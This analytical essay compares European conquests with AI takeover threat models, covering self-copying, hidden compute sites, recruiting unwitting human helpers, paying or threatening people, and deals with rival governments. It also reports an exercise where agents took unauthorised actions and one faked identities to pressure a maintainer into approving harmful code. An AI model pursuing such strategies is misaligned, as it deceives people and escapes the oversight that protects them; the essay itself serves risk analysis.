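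The Incas had also learned a great deal since Cajamarca. They set fire to Cuzco's thatched roofs with heated slingstones and tripped horses with weighted cords. In mountain gorges, where cavalry could not charge, they rolled boulders down on the Spanish columns sent to relieve the city. In January 1537 about 100 Spaniards and, by some estimates, 30,000 native auxiliaries attacked Manco's stronghold at Ollantaytambo. Manco's men held the steep terraces and flooded the plain below to stop the horses, and the attackers had to retreat.

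Spanish weapons had hardly changed in those five years. The Spaniards' lead had shrunk because the Incas had become better at fighting them, and by 1537 neither superior arms nor many allies were enough on ground the Incas had chosen. The Spaniards still held Cuzco, however, so they had kept some of their advantage.

### How imitation shrinks a lead

A small force with a narrow margin is especially vulnerable to opponents who learn. In the example with 900 attackers, a 120-fold advantage in effectiveness is enough to win under the linear law. If the defenders double their effectiveness, the advantage falls to 60-fold and the attackers lose.

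An army can stop walking into ambushes or move to steep ground as soon as it understands the danger. Adopting a new weapon takes longer, and learning to manufacture it takes longer still. The nomadic peoples of the North American plains adopted elements of European technology and, in Hoffman's account, used them to wage guerrilla war successfully into the nineteenth century. Europeans also helped others catch up by exporting guns to the rest of the world from the sixteenth century, and rulers across Asia and the Middle East hired European experts. In seventeenth-century China, even Jesuit missionaries had to help the emperor make better cannons.

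Hoffman thinks imitation failed to close the gap because Europeans kept improving the technology, while political and economic obstacles stopped other states from copying all of it. A ruler could buy good cannons from Europe, but would be behind again ten years later without the taxes, workshops and constant practice that produced better ones. Europeans eventually defeated the plains nomads too.

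Imitation protects the weaker side only if that side can copy the leader faster than the leader advances, and before it is defeated. Cortés took Tenochtitlan a little over two years after he landed in Mexico, which gave the Aztecs no chance to build cavalry or make steel. A leader that advances slowly gives its rivals longer to copy it, even if it starts far ahead.

### Conquest after industrialisation

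By the late nineteenth century, European armies had a large enough military lead that they might not have needed allies. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army under the British general Kitchener used artillery, machine guns and modern rifles against about 50,000 followers of the Mahdist state. It killed more than 10,000 of them and lost about 50 of its own, a ratio of more than 200 to 1. If a battle were fought as a series of duels, that ratio would be enough for 900 men to beat 100,000.

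But Kitchener had about 26,000 men, not 900, and roughly two-thirds of them were Egyptian or Sudanese. With fewer rifles, his army might not have kept the Mahdists at a distance, and its losses would have been much higher. The army that the East India Company used to conquer India depended even more on local recruits. Just before the rebellion of 1857, its Indian soldiers outnumbered Europeans by at least five to one.

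This shows that Europeans with a very large lead still used local troops, but not that they needed them to win battles. Local soldiers cost less than Europeans, and in tropical Africa they were less likely to die of disease. A better test is a conquest in which Europeans used few local troops. In 1830 France landed more than 30,000 soldiers near Algiers, and the city surrendered within three weeks. The French had better arms and did not need a large local ally, but they used a large army of their own. By the mid-1840s they had about 100,000 soldiers in Algeria and were still fighting to control the interior.

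The Algerian case suggests that an invader can replace local help with its own people, at great expense. A wider gap in military capability made battles easier to win, but invaders still needed people to guard roads, collect taxes and put down revolts. Local powers could also imitate the invaders. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery and used them to destroy an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

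### A vastly more capable AI system

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI system that could open a much wider gap. Once the system is better than its designers at AI research, it improves itself, and each improved version is better at making the next improvement. Eventually it greatly exceeds humans at strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and making money. It turns against people, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", once it has weapons or other technology that they cannot counter.

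Bostrom's argument depends on how quickly AI improves. If a system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, a rival project a few months behind cannot copy it in time, and the leader may gain a decisive strategic advantage. This would resemble Mexico, where the conquest was over before the Aztecs could adopt the invaders' weapons. If the change takes decades, several projects will probably advance together. Humans would then have time to adapt, as the Incas did, and could use other AI systems to help them.

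Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would lose to a superhuman system even if nobody can say how. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict the result without predicting the moves. They also think the system might use technology people do not yet understand, just as an army from two centuries ago could not have listed the weapons of a modern one. If so, the failure of today's experts to describe a convincing attack is weak evidence of safety.

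The chess comparison makes a fair point about prediction, but it assumes that skill decides the contest. Chess players start with equal pieces. The best chess program would lose to a competent club player if it started with only its king and pawns. An AI with almost no physical resources might be in the same position, or its intelligence might soon get it more resources.

Intelligence also differs from α in Lanchester's equations, which measures how well a fighter does in the actual contest. Research ability raises α only when it produces something that works, and new technology usually needs experiments, specialised factories and repeated testing. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. A faster designer could shorten the design work, but not necessarily the time needed to build a factory or find out whether a new material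 cracks.

A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that human projects are slow partly because people work slowly and organisations coordinate badly. They could add that an AI system might choose methods that need little new manufacturing, such as computer attacks or existing drones. Both replies are reasonable, and they make victory by a vastly more capable system plausible, but we can only guess how quickly it could turn knowledge into physical power. No conquest tests this, because both sides were always equally intelligent humans, even when Kitchener fought the Mahdists.

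### Copies instead of allies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity even if each were only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely from a computer. They would win through numbers, because software can be copied.

His estimate starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. As an illustration, if training took 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy took 10¹⁴ calculations a second, one copy would use about 3 × 10²¹ calculations in a year. The computing power used for training could therefore run more than 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky, working from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, also got several hundred million. He put this at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel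 of the US armed forces.

He expects the number to grow. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Humans might do most of the copying themselves, because putting AI systems to work throughout the economy would be profitable.

In this argument, an AI system's copies provide the numbers that local allies gave the conquistadors. Cortés could not turn 900 Europeans into 75,000, so he needed Native American allies, but an AI system with enough hardware could copy itself. Under the square law, doubling the number of copies increases fighting strength as much as making each copy four times as effective. Karnofsky's argument therefore requires a much smaller capability gap than Bostrom's.

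But extra copies may not help much outside a battle. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but scientific progress has not obviously sped up by that much. Hundreds of millions of identical researchers might also make the same mistakes and wait for the same experiments. Extra copies would help most with work that is easy to divide, such as searching software for weaknesses.

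Karnofsky deliberately assumes that the AI systems have goals of their own and will cooperate against humans. His reply to people who expect AI systems owned by rival companies to keep one another in check relies on the same assumption. If the systems are willing to join forces, he says, the relevant comparison is between the total strength of AI systems and that of humans. His reply is sound if the assumption is true, but the conquistadors did not stay united despite their common origin, and fellow Spaniards killed Pizarro. If many of the AI systems stayed on the human side, the ease of copying them would strengthen the defenders too.

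### Chips, electricity and physical labour

Unlike most invading armies, the copies would also depend entirely on computers, most of which would be in buildings that people own and supply with electricity. A conquistador who lost touch with Spain could still eat and fight, but an AI system stops working when its computers lose power.

Karnofsky accepts that this would make an AI victory harder. He thinks the systems would need at least one safe place to run. They might get one by persuading people to rent property for them, deceiving the company that hosts them, or making a deal with a government. Many copies might fit into a fairly small space, and the systems could spread over several sites. If they already operated many weapons, they could defend a site by force.

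All of these methods are possible, but most still need human help, which they were supposed to make unnecessary. Copies of an AI can do the work of human programmers, analysts and planners, but they cannot carry fuel or replace a broken transformer. A few human collaborators might be enough to set up a hidden site, but running one for years would take more people. Keeping up the supply of new chips would take a great many, because advanced chips come from a few very expensive factories that depend on specialised machines and materials from many countries.

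Dependence on human labour would not by itself prevent an AI takeover. By Hoffman's figures, perhaps 150,000 people of Spanish ancestry lived among 8 to 10 million Native Americans in Spanish America in the 1570s. The Spanish lived off native tribute and forced labour, and ruled without a large army of occupation. An AI system could in principle do something similar if it could pay, deceive or threaten the people who ran power stations and chip factories. But it would then need them to keep obeying, and a few hundred engineers who refused to work, or deliberately worked badly, could do serious damage.

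Robots would reduce this dependence as they took over more of the work, but they would end it only when they could maintain the power supply, make chips, and repair or replace one another without people. A chip factory where robots did 95 percent of the work would still depend on the people who did the rest.

Building enough robots would also take time. If there were a million capable robots and their number doubled every year, it would take about ten years to reach a billion. An AI system could manage with far fewer if it did not try to run the whole economy. Existing chips last for years, so at first the system might need only enough robots to guard its sites, keep the power on and make repairs.

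Limits on hardware and labour therefore protect much less against an AI system that waits than against one that tries to take over soon, because companies and armies have their own reasons to build robots and connect them to AI systems. The fictional AI system in Yudkowsky and Soares's book needs human workers at first and replaces them later. A real system could similarly delay its treacherous turn until people had built most of what it needed.

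### Tests of autonomous network attacks

Computer intrusion is the part of these scenarios that researchers can test most directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how well advanced AI systems can attack simulated computer networks without human help. Even a perfect score on these tests would fall far short of an AI takeover. An AI would also have to keep control of a network after its owners noticed the intrusion, and a simulation cannot show how real organisations would respond over weeks or months. Simulated attacks also don't require a model to secure its own electricity supply, obtain chips or defend a building. An intrusion could still give an AI power beyond the computers it reached if people kept following instructions that came through them, as the Incas kept obeying Atahualpa. The extent of that power would depend on how soon those people found out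 who was giving the orders, and whether they could switch to another way of running things.

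## What local allies added to the conquests

The conquest of Mexico is the clearest case of a small European force winning alongside a very large native army. It is also a good test of what allies contributed, because Cortés had to fight the Tlaxcalans before they became his most important allies. That war showed how well the Spaniards could fight with almost no local help.

### Why Tlaxcala first fought Cortés

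Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four provinces east of Tenochtitlan that had kept the Aztecs out for decades. According to a 2007 HistoryNet article, Cortés marched towards it in August 1519 with 300 Spaniards, and with 50 warriors and 200 porters from the Totonacs, a people of the Gulf coast. In *Xicotencatl*, a study of the general who commanded Tlaxcala's army, the anthropologist Ross Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans had reason to be suspicious because, as far as they knew, the Totonacs still paid tribute to the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans placed a small party in the Spaniards' path, perhaps to find out whether the strangers were hostile. When the Spaniards attacked it, about 3,000 hidden warriors ambushed them.

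In the battles that followed, Spanish guns, crossbows and horsemen kept the Tlaxcalans from overrunning the camp but could not defeat them. Cortés was soon down to about 250 Spaniards, most of them wounded and many close to mutiny. HistoryNet estimates that the porters had carried enough ammunition for 7 to 12 hours of hard fighting. They could also carry about 5,000 pounds of maize, less than five days' food for an expedition of 550 people. Hassig thinks Cortés would inevitably have lost if the war had gone on.

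The figures come from Spanish veterans, who had a motive to exaggerate the danger because they hoped for rewards from the king. This is still good evidence that Spanish arms alone were not enough for a force of a few hundred. In 1521 Cortés had about three times as many Spaniards, but he was fighting an empire much stronger than Tlaxcala.

### Why Tlaxcala then joined him

Tlaxcala's rulers disagreed about the war. Maxixcatl, whose province had the main market, competed for influence with Xicotencatl the Elder, whose province controlled the army. The elder Xicotencatl's son, Xicotencatl the Younger, commanded the troops, so a quick victory would have strengthened his family. When losses mounted without a victory, the council ordered him to stop fighting. He ignored the order until the troops from Maxixcatl's province and from Huexotzinco, an allied city, went home and left him with too few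 men to win.

Hassig suspects that the two families would have ended up on opposite sides regardless of the merits. But the council also had a strategic reason to ally with Cortés. The Aztecs had conquered or won over Tlaxcala's neighbours, and according to HistoryNet, Tlaxcala was perhaps no more than 20 years from defeat. Using Cortés's small army might prevent that in a way that destroying it would not, and the Tlaxcalans had just seen what Spanish weapons could do to a line of infantry. The Spaniards entered Tlaxcala as allies on 23 September 1519.

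Hoffman's claim that the allies were backing a likely winner is only partly right about Tlaxcala. Its rulers wanted Spanish weapons, but they also knew from experience that the Spaniards could lose. Cortés was useful to them mainly because Tlaxcala was already losing a war to the Aztecs. His few hundred men would have had much less to offer a region at peace.

### What the allies supplied

The Tlaxcalans provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the land and of local ways of fighting, food, and a safe place to retreat to, according to the archaeologist David Carballo in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Porters mattered because Mexico had no draft animals or wheeled vehicles, so people had to carry all the maize and gunpowder. Cortés also needed an interpreter to negotiate. *Invasion of Mexico*, from University of Texas Libraries, credits his interpreter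 Malintzin, an Indigenous woman, with making his meeting with the Tlaxcalan leaders possible.

The allies' most important contribution may have been a safe place to retreat. When the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520, Cortés lost more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans, by Hassig's figures. Nancy Fitch (2004), in *Spaniards learn that the Tlaxcalans continue to support them*, reproduces the account of Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a survivor. He remembered 440 Spaniards, all wounded, with 20 horses, 12 crossbowmen, 7 musketeers and no gunpowder. They did not know whether the Tlaxcalans would still accept them. The younger Xicotencatl argued against renewing the alliance, but the rulers overruled him and took the Spaniards in. If he had won that argument, Cortés's expedition would probably have ended there, so this episode comes close to showing that the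 expedition needed its allies, which a headcount of the army cannot do.

Allies also helped create the Spaniards' technological lead. Tlaxcalans cut and shaped the timber for the 13 small ships that Cortés launched on the lake around Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo had wondered whether the Spaniards could have won without those ships. If they could not, Tlaxcalans helped build a decisive piece of Spanish technology, and nobody can separate technology's share of the victory from the allies' share.

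### How much of the army was native

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. That is roughly right for the siege of 1521, though slightly low. Hoffman gives figures of 900 Europeans and 75,000 allies, which make the army almost 99 percent native. With 900 Europeans, 98 percent would mean only about 44,000 allies. HistoryNet also says that by the end the Spaniards were never more than 1 percent of the forces fighting the Aztecs.

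Cortés's own numbers put the allies' share even higher. *New perspectives on the conquest of Mexico* quotes his count of 86 horsemen, 118 men with crossbows or guns, and about 700 foot soldiers. In a letter in the American Historical Association's *Cortes tries to take Tenochtitlan*, he claims that more than 150,000 warriors took part on one day of the siege. By those figures, well under 1 percent of the fighters were Spanish.

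None of these counts is reliable. According to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*, the Spaniards' reports of their own services deliberately understated the native forces. The Tlaxcalans answered with a painted record in which they rescued Cortés during the siege. But the allies' share of the army hardly depends on their exact number. Even if there were only 20,000 of them, they made up about 96 percent of it.

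At the start of the war, however, the native share was far below 98 percent. When Cortés marched on Tlaxcala, only 50 of his 350 fighters, or 14 percent, were native. He acquired a native army only once he was among Mexico's strongest powers, after a war that he was losing.

### Towns that stayed out

Many of the Aztec empire's subjects helped Cortés by not defending it. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Making Historical Arguments* calls these hundreds of thousands of people "passive allies" of the Spaniards.

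Their absence especially hurt the Aztecs because an Aztec army carried about eight days' food, which HistoryNet calculates was enough to fight a battle 36 miles from home and march back. To go farther, it had to collect food from subject towns along the road. When a town stopped cooperating, Aztec armies therefore had fewer soldiers and could not march as far. In early 1521, Cortés and his allies attacked or won over the towns around the lake, and cut the capital off from supporters farther away.

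A few towns did try to help the Aztecs. During the siege, Matlaltzinco, Malinalco and a third town, all about 30 miles away, agreed to attack the besiegers from behind. Cortés sent 120 Spaniards and a large body of allies against them, and later another 100 Spaniards. Each time, he sent away more than a tenth of his Spanish force while the Aztecs were attacking his camps. Responding to nine such threats at once would have taken all his Spanish troops.

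### Allies who left and came back

Some allies joined late, when the siege was going well. Soon after it began, people from the lakeside city of Xochimilco and from some Otomí villages came to offer their help. Cortés wrote in a letter that they asked him to forgive their delay (Fitch 2004, *Cortes wins new Indian allies and strategizes how best to deploy*). He was not sure of them, and told them to come ready to fight in two days so that he would know whether they were "true allies" (Fitch 2004, *Cortes decides to destroy Tenochtitlan*). *New perspectives on the conquest of Mexico* links their decision to how well supplied the Spaniards were by then.

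On 30 June 1521 the Aztecs captured dozens of Spaniards (68, according to Hassig) on a causeway and later sacrificed them. Many of Cortés's allies went home, but they later returned. The usual explanation is that Aztec priests had predicted a great victory within eight days, and none came. The allies also had more ordinary reasons to think that Cortés might still win. He had sent horsemen to protect allied towns, and a ship had arrived on the coast with gunpowder, crossbows and more soldiers.

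All this fits the idea that people supported whichever side they expected to win. Hassig adds that changing sides was common in Mesoamerican warfare, and that Cortés did not punish the allies who left. The prospect of victory explains why Xochimilco joined, but not why Tlaxcala's rulers renewed their alliance in 1520, when the Spaniards had never looked weaker. That decision kept the expedition alive, and the rulers used the Spaniards' weakness to ask for more, including lordship over three nearby cities.

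### Who used whom

Several historians reject the picture of Spaniards cleverly manipulating native peoples. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall argues that those peoples pursued their own political aims and that the conquest was in many ways a civil war among them. Laura Matthew and Michel Oudijk edited *Indian Conquistadors*, a collection of essays on the native troops. According to StrategyPage's review, they think scholars have played down these troops for different political reasons, such as a wish to justify Spanish rule. Matthew (2012), in *Memories of Conquest*, treats the Nahua, Zapotec and Mixtec soldiers who went on to invade Guatemala as conquistadors themselves.

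Hassig's account of Cholula supports this view well. In October 1519, Cortés detoured to the city on his way to Tenochtitlan and massacred its nobles. Spanish writers said he had discovered a plot involving a hidden Aztec army. Hassig finds no evidence of this army and doubts that the Aztecs had time to send one. Cholula had recently left its alliance with Tlaxcala and joined the Aztecs, and Maxixcatl had family ties there. The massacre brought the city back to Tlaxcala's side and left the Spaniards little chance of peace with the Aztecs. Hassig infers a motive from who benefited, but his theory explains the detour better than the Spanish one.

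Cortés could also exploit divisions within Tlaxcala. In the spring of 1521, after smallpox had killed Maxixcatl, he hanged the Tlaxcalan commander Xicotencatl the Younger for desertion. Since no one else was hanged for leaving, Hassig suspects that Cortés wanted to get rid of an opponent, and that a rival Tlaxcalan commander encouraged him.

It is harder to explain why the Tlaxcalans did not expect to be conquered next. Kokotajlo noticed that a force frightening enough to be a useful ally should also have frightened them as a future enemy. Part of the answer must be that there were so few Spaniards and that the Aztecs were a much more immediate danger. Carballo, in his article for Oxford University Press, adds that the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans understood empire differently. In central Mexico, a victorious city usually taxed the losers and left their rulers, religion and trade alone. The Tlaxcalans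 had no experience of the direct control that Spain was beginning to impose.

If this is right, the local allies made a reasonable prediction from the conquests they knew about, and it failed because the Spaniards were a new kind of conqueror. But there is little evidence of what the allies expected in 1519. Later Tlaxcalan records are unreliable because their makers wanted favours from the Spanish king. One shows local people giving Cortés turkeys as he entered Tlaxcala, whereas an Otomí map of his arrival shows Spanish horsemen beheading native people.

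The alliance brought Tlaxcala some benefits, including partial self-government for the rest of the sixteenth century. But while its rulers had set terms for Cortés in 1520, after the conquest they were petitioning the Spanish crown to excuse them from tribute in return for their military help.

### How a lead and allies work together

Armies in central Mexico tried to break the opposing line, pour through the gap and attack from the sides. This was difficult when both armies had the same weapons, so the breach that Hoffman credits to Spanish weapons and horsemen was very useful to an ally with as many soldiers as Tlaxcala. In the last battles, according to HistoryNet, the Tlaxcalans sometimes dressed a few Spaniards as native warriors and hid them in the ranks until the Aztecs had committed to an attack.

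HistoryNet calls the conquest a Tlaxcalan victory for which the Spaniards took credit. But according to the same article, Spanish arms did the one thing that Tlaxcala's arms could not, so it seems fairer to call it a joint victory.

Lanchester's laws give a rough idea of how much difference allies make. In the invented example, 900 attackers faced 100,000 defenders. Suppose that 75,000 allies now join the attackers, and that each ally fights exactly as well as a defender. Let q be the number of times more effective each of the 900 is than a defender. Under the linear law, the attackers' strengths simply add up, so they win if

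900q + 75,000 > 100,000

This requires q to be about 28. Under the square law, Lanchester's rule for mixed forces is to multiply the size of each group by the square root of its effectiveness before adding:

900√q + 75,000 > 100,000

The square root of q must then be about 28, and q itself about 770.

| Attacking force | Advantage needed, linear law | Advantage needed, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 900 alone | 111 | 12,300 |
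| 900 with 75,000 allies | 28 | 770 |
| 900 with 90,000 allies | 11 | 123 |

The 75,000 allies reduce the advantage the 900 need to a quarter under the linear law and to a sixteenth under the square law. People who change sides count twice, because they weaken one army and strengthen the other. If 12,500 of the defenders joined the attackers, each side would have 87,500 ordinary fighters, and the 900 would need no advantage. The same would be true if 25,000 defenders stayed at home.

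Even these figures probably overstate what the Spaniards needed, because the calculation adds Spanish and allied strength as if they were independent. In Mexico, the Spaniards made their allies more effective by breaking the Aztec line. If this made each of the 75,000 allies a third more effective, the allies alone would match the 100,000 defenders under the linear law.

The calculation works less well for Peru. Restall writes that the Spaniards began the siege of Cuzco with fewer than 1,000 native allies and ended up with more than 4,000, after two of Manco's brothers switched to their side. Under the linear law, 4,000 allies who fought as well as the besiegers would have reduced the number of enemies each Spaniard had to match only from 526 to about 505. Yet Restall thinks that without allies, Pizarro's forces would probably have been destroyed in the siege. If he is right, the allies must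 have contributed something that Lanchester's equations leave out, such as food or information.

### Conquest as a growing coalition

Kokotajlo describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. A conqueror has to be a better Schelling point than any rival, meaning a leader people choose partly because they expect others to do the same. The conqueror must also defeat rivals in battle, but not all at once. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, possibly including some of the people just defeated.

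Growth of this kind can be fast. Suppose a force of 900 keeps beating opponents of its own size, and half of each defeated army joins it. The force grows by half after every victory and has about 78,000 fighters after 11, without ever having to beat an army larger than itself. One participant in the discussion compared this to an epidemic and suggested that once a conqueror's advantage passes a certain threshold, the extent of the conquest may depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage. Kokotajlo agreed.

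In Mexico the coalition grew from 350 fighters to tens of thousands in less than two years. Some of the allies then fought in further Spanish campaigns, from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. But the growth followed Kokotajlo's pattern only loosely, because the largest gain came from Tlaxcala, which the Spaniards had failed to defeat. The Spaniards struggled where they had no comparable ally. In Yucatán, according to Restall, they had to depend on unreliable agreements with families who each ruled a small area, and they never controlled the whole peninsula.

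The Portuguese in Asia also depended on local help. Scammell (1980), in *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia*, argues that Europeans succeeded mainly because they exploited local conflicts and obtained local aid. He sees little merit in explanations based on superior morale, diet or firearms. At Goa, Albuquerque used whatever he could find, including mercenaries, war elephants, musicians and dancing girls. If Scammell is right, Albuquerque, who is Kokotajlo's best example of what a modest lead can achieve, also had a great deal of local help.

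A reader called Pongo objected that this kind of growth should stall, because holding conquered territory takes soldiers and conquered people may not be willing to serve. Kokotajlo pointed to the native armies that the conquistadors raised, and argued that empires would never have grown large if ruling territory usually used up more resources than it supplied. Pongo then asked why no empire had ever taken over the whole world. Kokotajlo accepted that empires become harder to hold as they grow, because distances and language barriers increase and people quarrel more when their enemies are weak and far away. Another participant estimated that large premodern empires reached a limit at around 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million but split within a generation.

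Another reason to expect growth to stall is that a coalition that keeps growing eventually becomes the strongest power in the region, which gives its neighbours a reason to unite against it. Tlaxcala joined Cortés to resist such a power. But the people of Xochimilco joined the side that seemed to be winning, and we can't tell from Mexico alone which response is more common.

Some of the limits Europeans faced in working with local allies would hardly apply to an AI system, which could send messages instantly and speak every major language. But its human collaborators could still fall out with one another, or turn against it once it became more dangerous than their other enemies.

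### An extra condition and a lower threshold

An AI system that needed human collaborators to take over would have to secure their help, which a system able to win alone would not. But with that help, a less capable system could succeed, just as 75,000 allies reduced the advantage needed from 111 to 28.

Some invented probabilities show how the two effects combine. Suppose an AI system has a 5 percent chance of gaining a lead large enough to win alone, and a 40 percent chance of gaining a smaller lead that would be enough only with human help. If it would find enough help one time in four, the smaller lead adds 10 percentage points to the risk, for a total of 15 percent. The need for collaborators should reassure anyone who had put the risk at 45 percent because they thought the smaller lead was enough by itself. Anyone who had put it at 5 percent, thinking only an overwhelming lead was dangerous,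 should now be more worried.

The collaboration explanation therefore lowers some estimates of the risk and raises others. How much it changes them depends on how easily an AI system could find people to help it. The Tlaxcalans could ally with Cortés without trusting him or wanting Spain to rule Mexico, because his weapons might defeat an enemy they could not defeat themselves.

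## Could an AI system recruit human collaborators?

Few people would agree to help an AI system take control of humanity, but it could instead ask someone to rent a warehouse, approve a piece of software or sign a trade agreement. Anyone who did so would be a human collaborator. What the AI would need to offer depends on how much the collaborator knows and why they help.

| Collaborator | What the AI must offer | What the person must believe | Where recruitment can fail |
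|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who does not know whom they serve | An ordinary job, request or service | The client is genuine and the task is harmless | The person checks, or someone notices how several tasks fit together |
| Someone the AI pays or threatens | Money, or safety from harm | The AI will pay, or can carry out its threat | The money runs out, or the person goes to the police |
| Someone who knowingly takes the AI's side | Power, technology, protection or a cause | They will be better off if the AI wins | The person expects the AI to discard them afterwards |

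A person can move from one row to another. For example, a bookkeeper might join what looks like an ordinary company, discover the truth a year later, and stay for the salary.

### People who do not know whom they serve

Unwitting helpers could include almost everyone who works on AI. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI-risk researcher Carl Shulman described a possible takeover in which AI systems had secretly gained control of the computers people use to train and monitor them. The companies would keep getting good reports, so they would keep supplying chips and electricity and building robots. A country with a largely automated army might not learn the truth until the army ignored an order.

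In this scenario the AI systems hardly have to recruit anyone, because the engineers already want to build more AI. But first the AI systems must all be willing to act together, and computer security must fail without anyone noticing. Until then, Shulman told Patel, the systems would have to keep producing whatever human evaluators rated highly, including good plans for suppressing an AI revolt. He thought no human conspiracy had ever faced anything so difficult. He put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five, though his estimate varied from day to day.

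AI systems that acted earlier, perhaps because they expected newer rivals to replace them, would have to find helpers one at a time. They could look on RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 that lets AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) post jobs, choose workers and pay them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports the site's own count of more than 776,000 sign-ups.

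In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 jobs publicly visible on the site about two weeks after its launch. Of these, 99 had arrived through channels meant for software rather than the ordinary web page. The median pay was $25 per worker. One of the 99 asked for someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. The site labelled the client as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including nearly all of the 99, so workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them.

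People can use the same channels as AI agents, so this does not prove that agents posted 99 jobs on their own initiative. Mehta and Deshkumar point to signs of automation, such as an account that posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, but a person with a simple script could have done that. They also give conflicting totals for applications and for places filled, so it is unclear how many people did any work. The listings do show that many people will apply for a job without knowing who set it or why.

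People whose job includes checking are harder to fool. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a computer-security exercise 122 times with seven models, which had open internet access and their developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

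In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

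The agent was trying to finish its exercise, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. AISI cannot say how far the agent thought it was dealing with real people. The episode is therefore evidence that an AI system can decide to seek human help by deception, but not that this agent was seeking power.

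The attempt failed because people took ordinary precautions. Besides the maintainer, a member of the public grew suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being vigilant. The agents had more success with one another. One posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

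### Payment and threats

An AI system that wanted people to do something they would normally refuse could pay them. Shulman suggested to Patel that it might steal the money, as North Korea steals cryptocurrency, and hire people online, including criminals, under false pretences. At RentAHuman's median price, $1 million would pay for 40,000 small jobs. But a hidden data centre needs electricians and technicians who come back every week and can see what they are working on. Shulman said that tens of billions of stolen dollars would not be enough to build an army on the scale of a nation's.

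Patel objected that even spending the money would be awkward, since banks want a physical person to open an account and regulations slow everything down. An AI system could hire someone to open the account, but that person could then steal the money, and the AI could hardly report the theft to the police.

Workers have the same problem in reverse. No legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, as JURIST points out, so it is unclear whom an unpaid worker could sue. RentAHuman addresses this by holding the payment until the work is complete. For Mehta and Deshkumar's study, one of the two researchers applied for a job on the site that required him to follow an Instagram page. He followed it and sent proof, but the client never accepted his application or paid him. A single test is little evidence about the site as a whole, but it shows how a client can get the work before owing anything.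 An AI system that did this would soon put off anyone it needed more than once.

An AI system could spend less by threatening people than by paying them, provided they believed the threats. Shulman argued that an AI system able to make a biological weapon that could kill most people would have as much bargaining power as a nuclear-armed state. It could deter governments from destroying its computers. It might also threaten individual leaders, or offer protection to those who surrendered.

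A threat works only if its target believes that the AI can carry it out and will hold back if the target obeys. Patel doubted the second part. He thought governments might see that losing most of their people was better than losing all power to an AI system. Shulman replied that officials would be choosing between certain death now and a promise that might be true. I think he is right about many individual officials, but everyone who hears about an open threat learns that the AI is hostile, and the AI's unwitting helpers are useful only as long as they don't know that.

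### Factions and governments that take its side

The faction that wins Kokotajlo's imagined war has AI advisers. It starts out thinking it has acquired a useful tool, much as a government might hire a foreign military adviser, and is not the AI's servant at that point.

Better advice could explain why this faction wins, but not why it can no longer dismiss its advisers. Kokotajlo writes only that the advisers "somehow" become the rulers, which is the hardest step in the story. The faction might gradually give them control of its drones, communications and supply planning, because doing this work more slowly would help its enemies. By the end of the war, switching off the advisers would mean disarming itself. A faction that had kept people trained to do this work would be in a much better position, but it might have fought less well.

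Shulman described a more direct approach to Patel. AI systems that had escaped human control could contact countries behind in the AI race, such as North Korea, Russia or China, and offer them the technology to catch up. In return, the country would provide workers, a site, and robots or computers that the AI systems controlled. The ally would also grow stronger quickly. Shulman recalled that the US military destroyed Iraqi forces at a ratio of roughly 100 to 1, largely because its weapons were better aimed. If AI systems could improve an ally's weapons that much, they would need fewer allies, and other countries might soon find the ally too dangerous to attack.

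Patel could not imagine a government stupid enough to accept the deal. Shulman answered that the AI systems could argue that they never chose the officials who governed them, that they had nothing against humanity, and that another country would accept if this one refused.

Governments have made bargains of roughly this kind with people they distrusted. In the 1920s the Soviet Union let Germany secretly train pilots and test tanks on its territory, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade, in exchange for access to German military expertise. Each side had good reason to fear the other, and in 1941 Germany invaded. Tlaxcala joined Cortés because it feared the Aztecs more. But an escaped AI system would be a much stranger partner than Germany, which the Soviet government understood fairly well and had recently seen defeated.

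The AI would need only one government to agree. If it approached 20 governments and each had an independent 10 percent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepted would be 88 percent. However, the first to refuse could warn the others.

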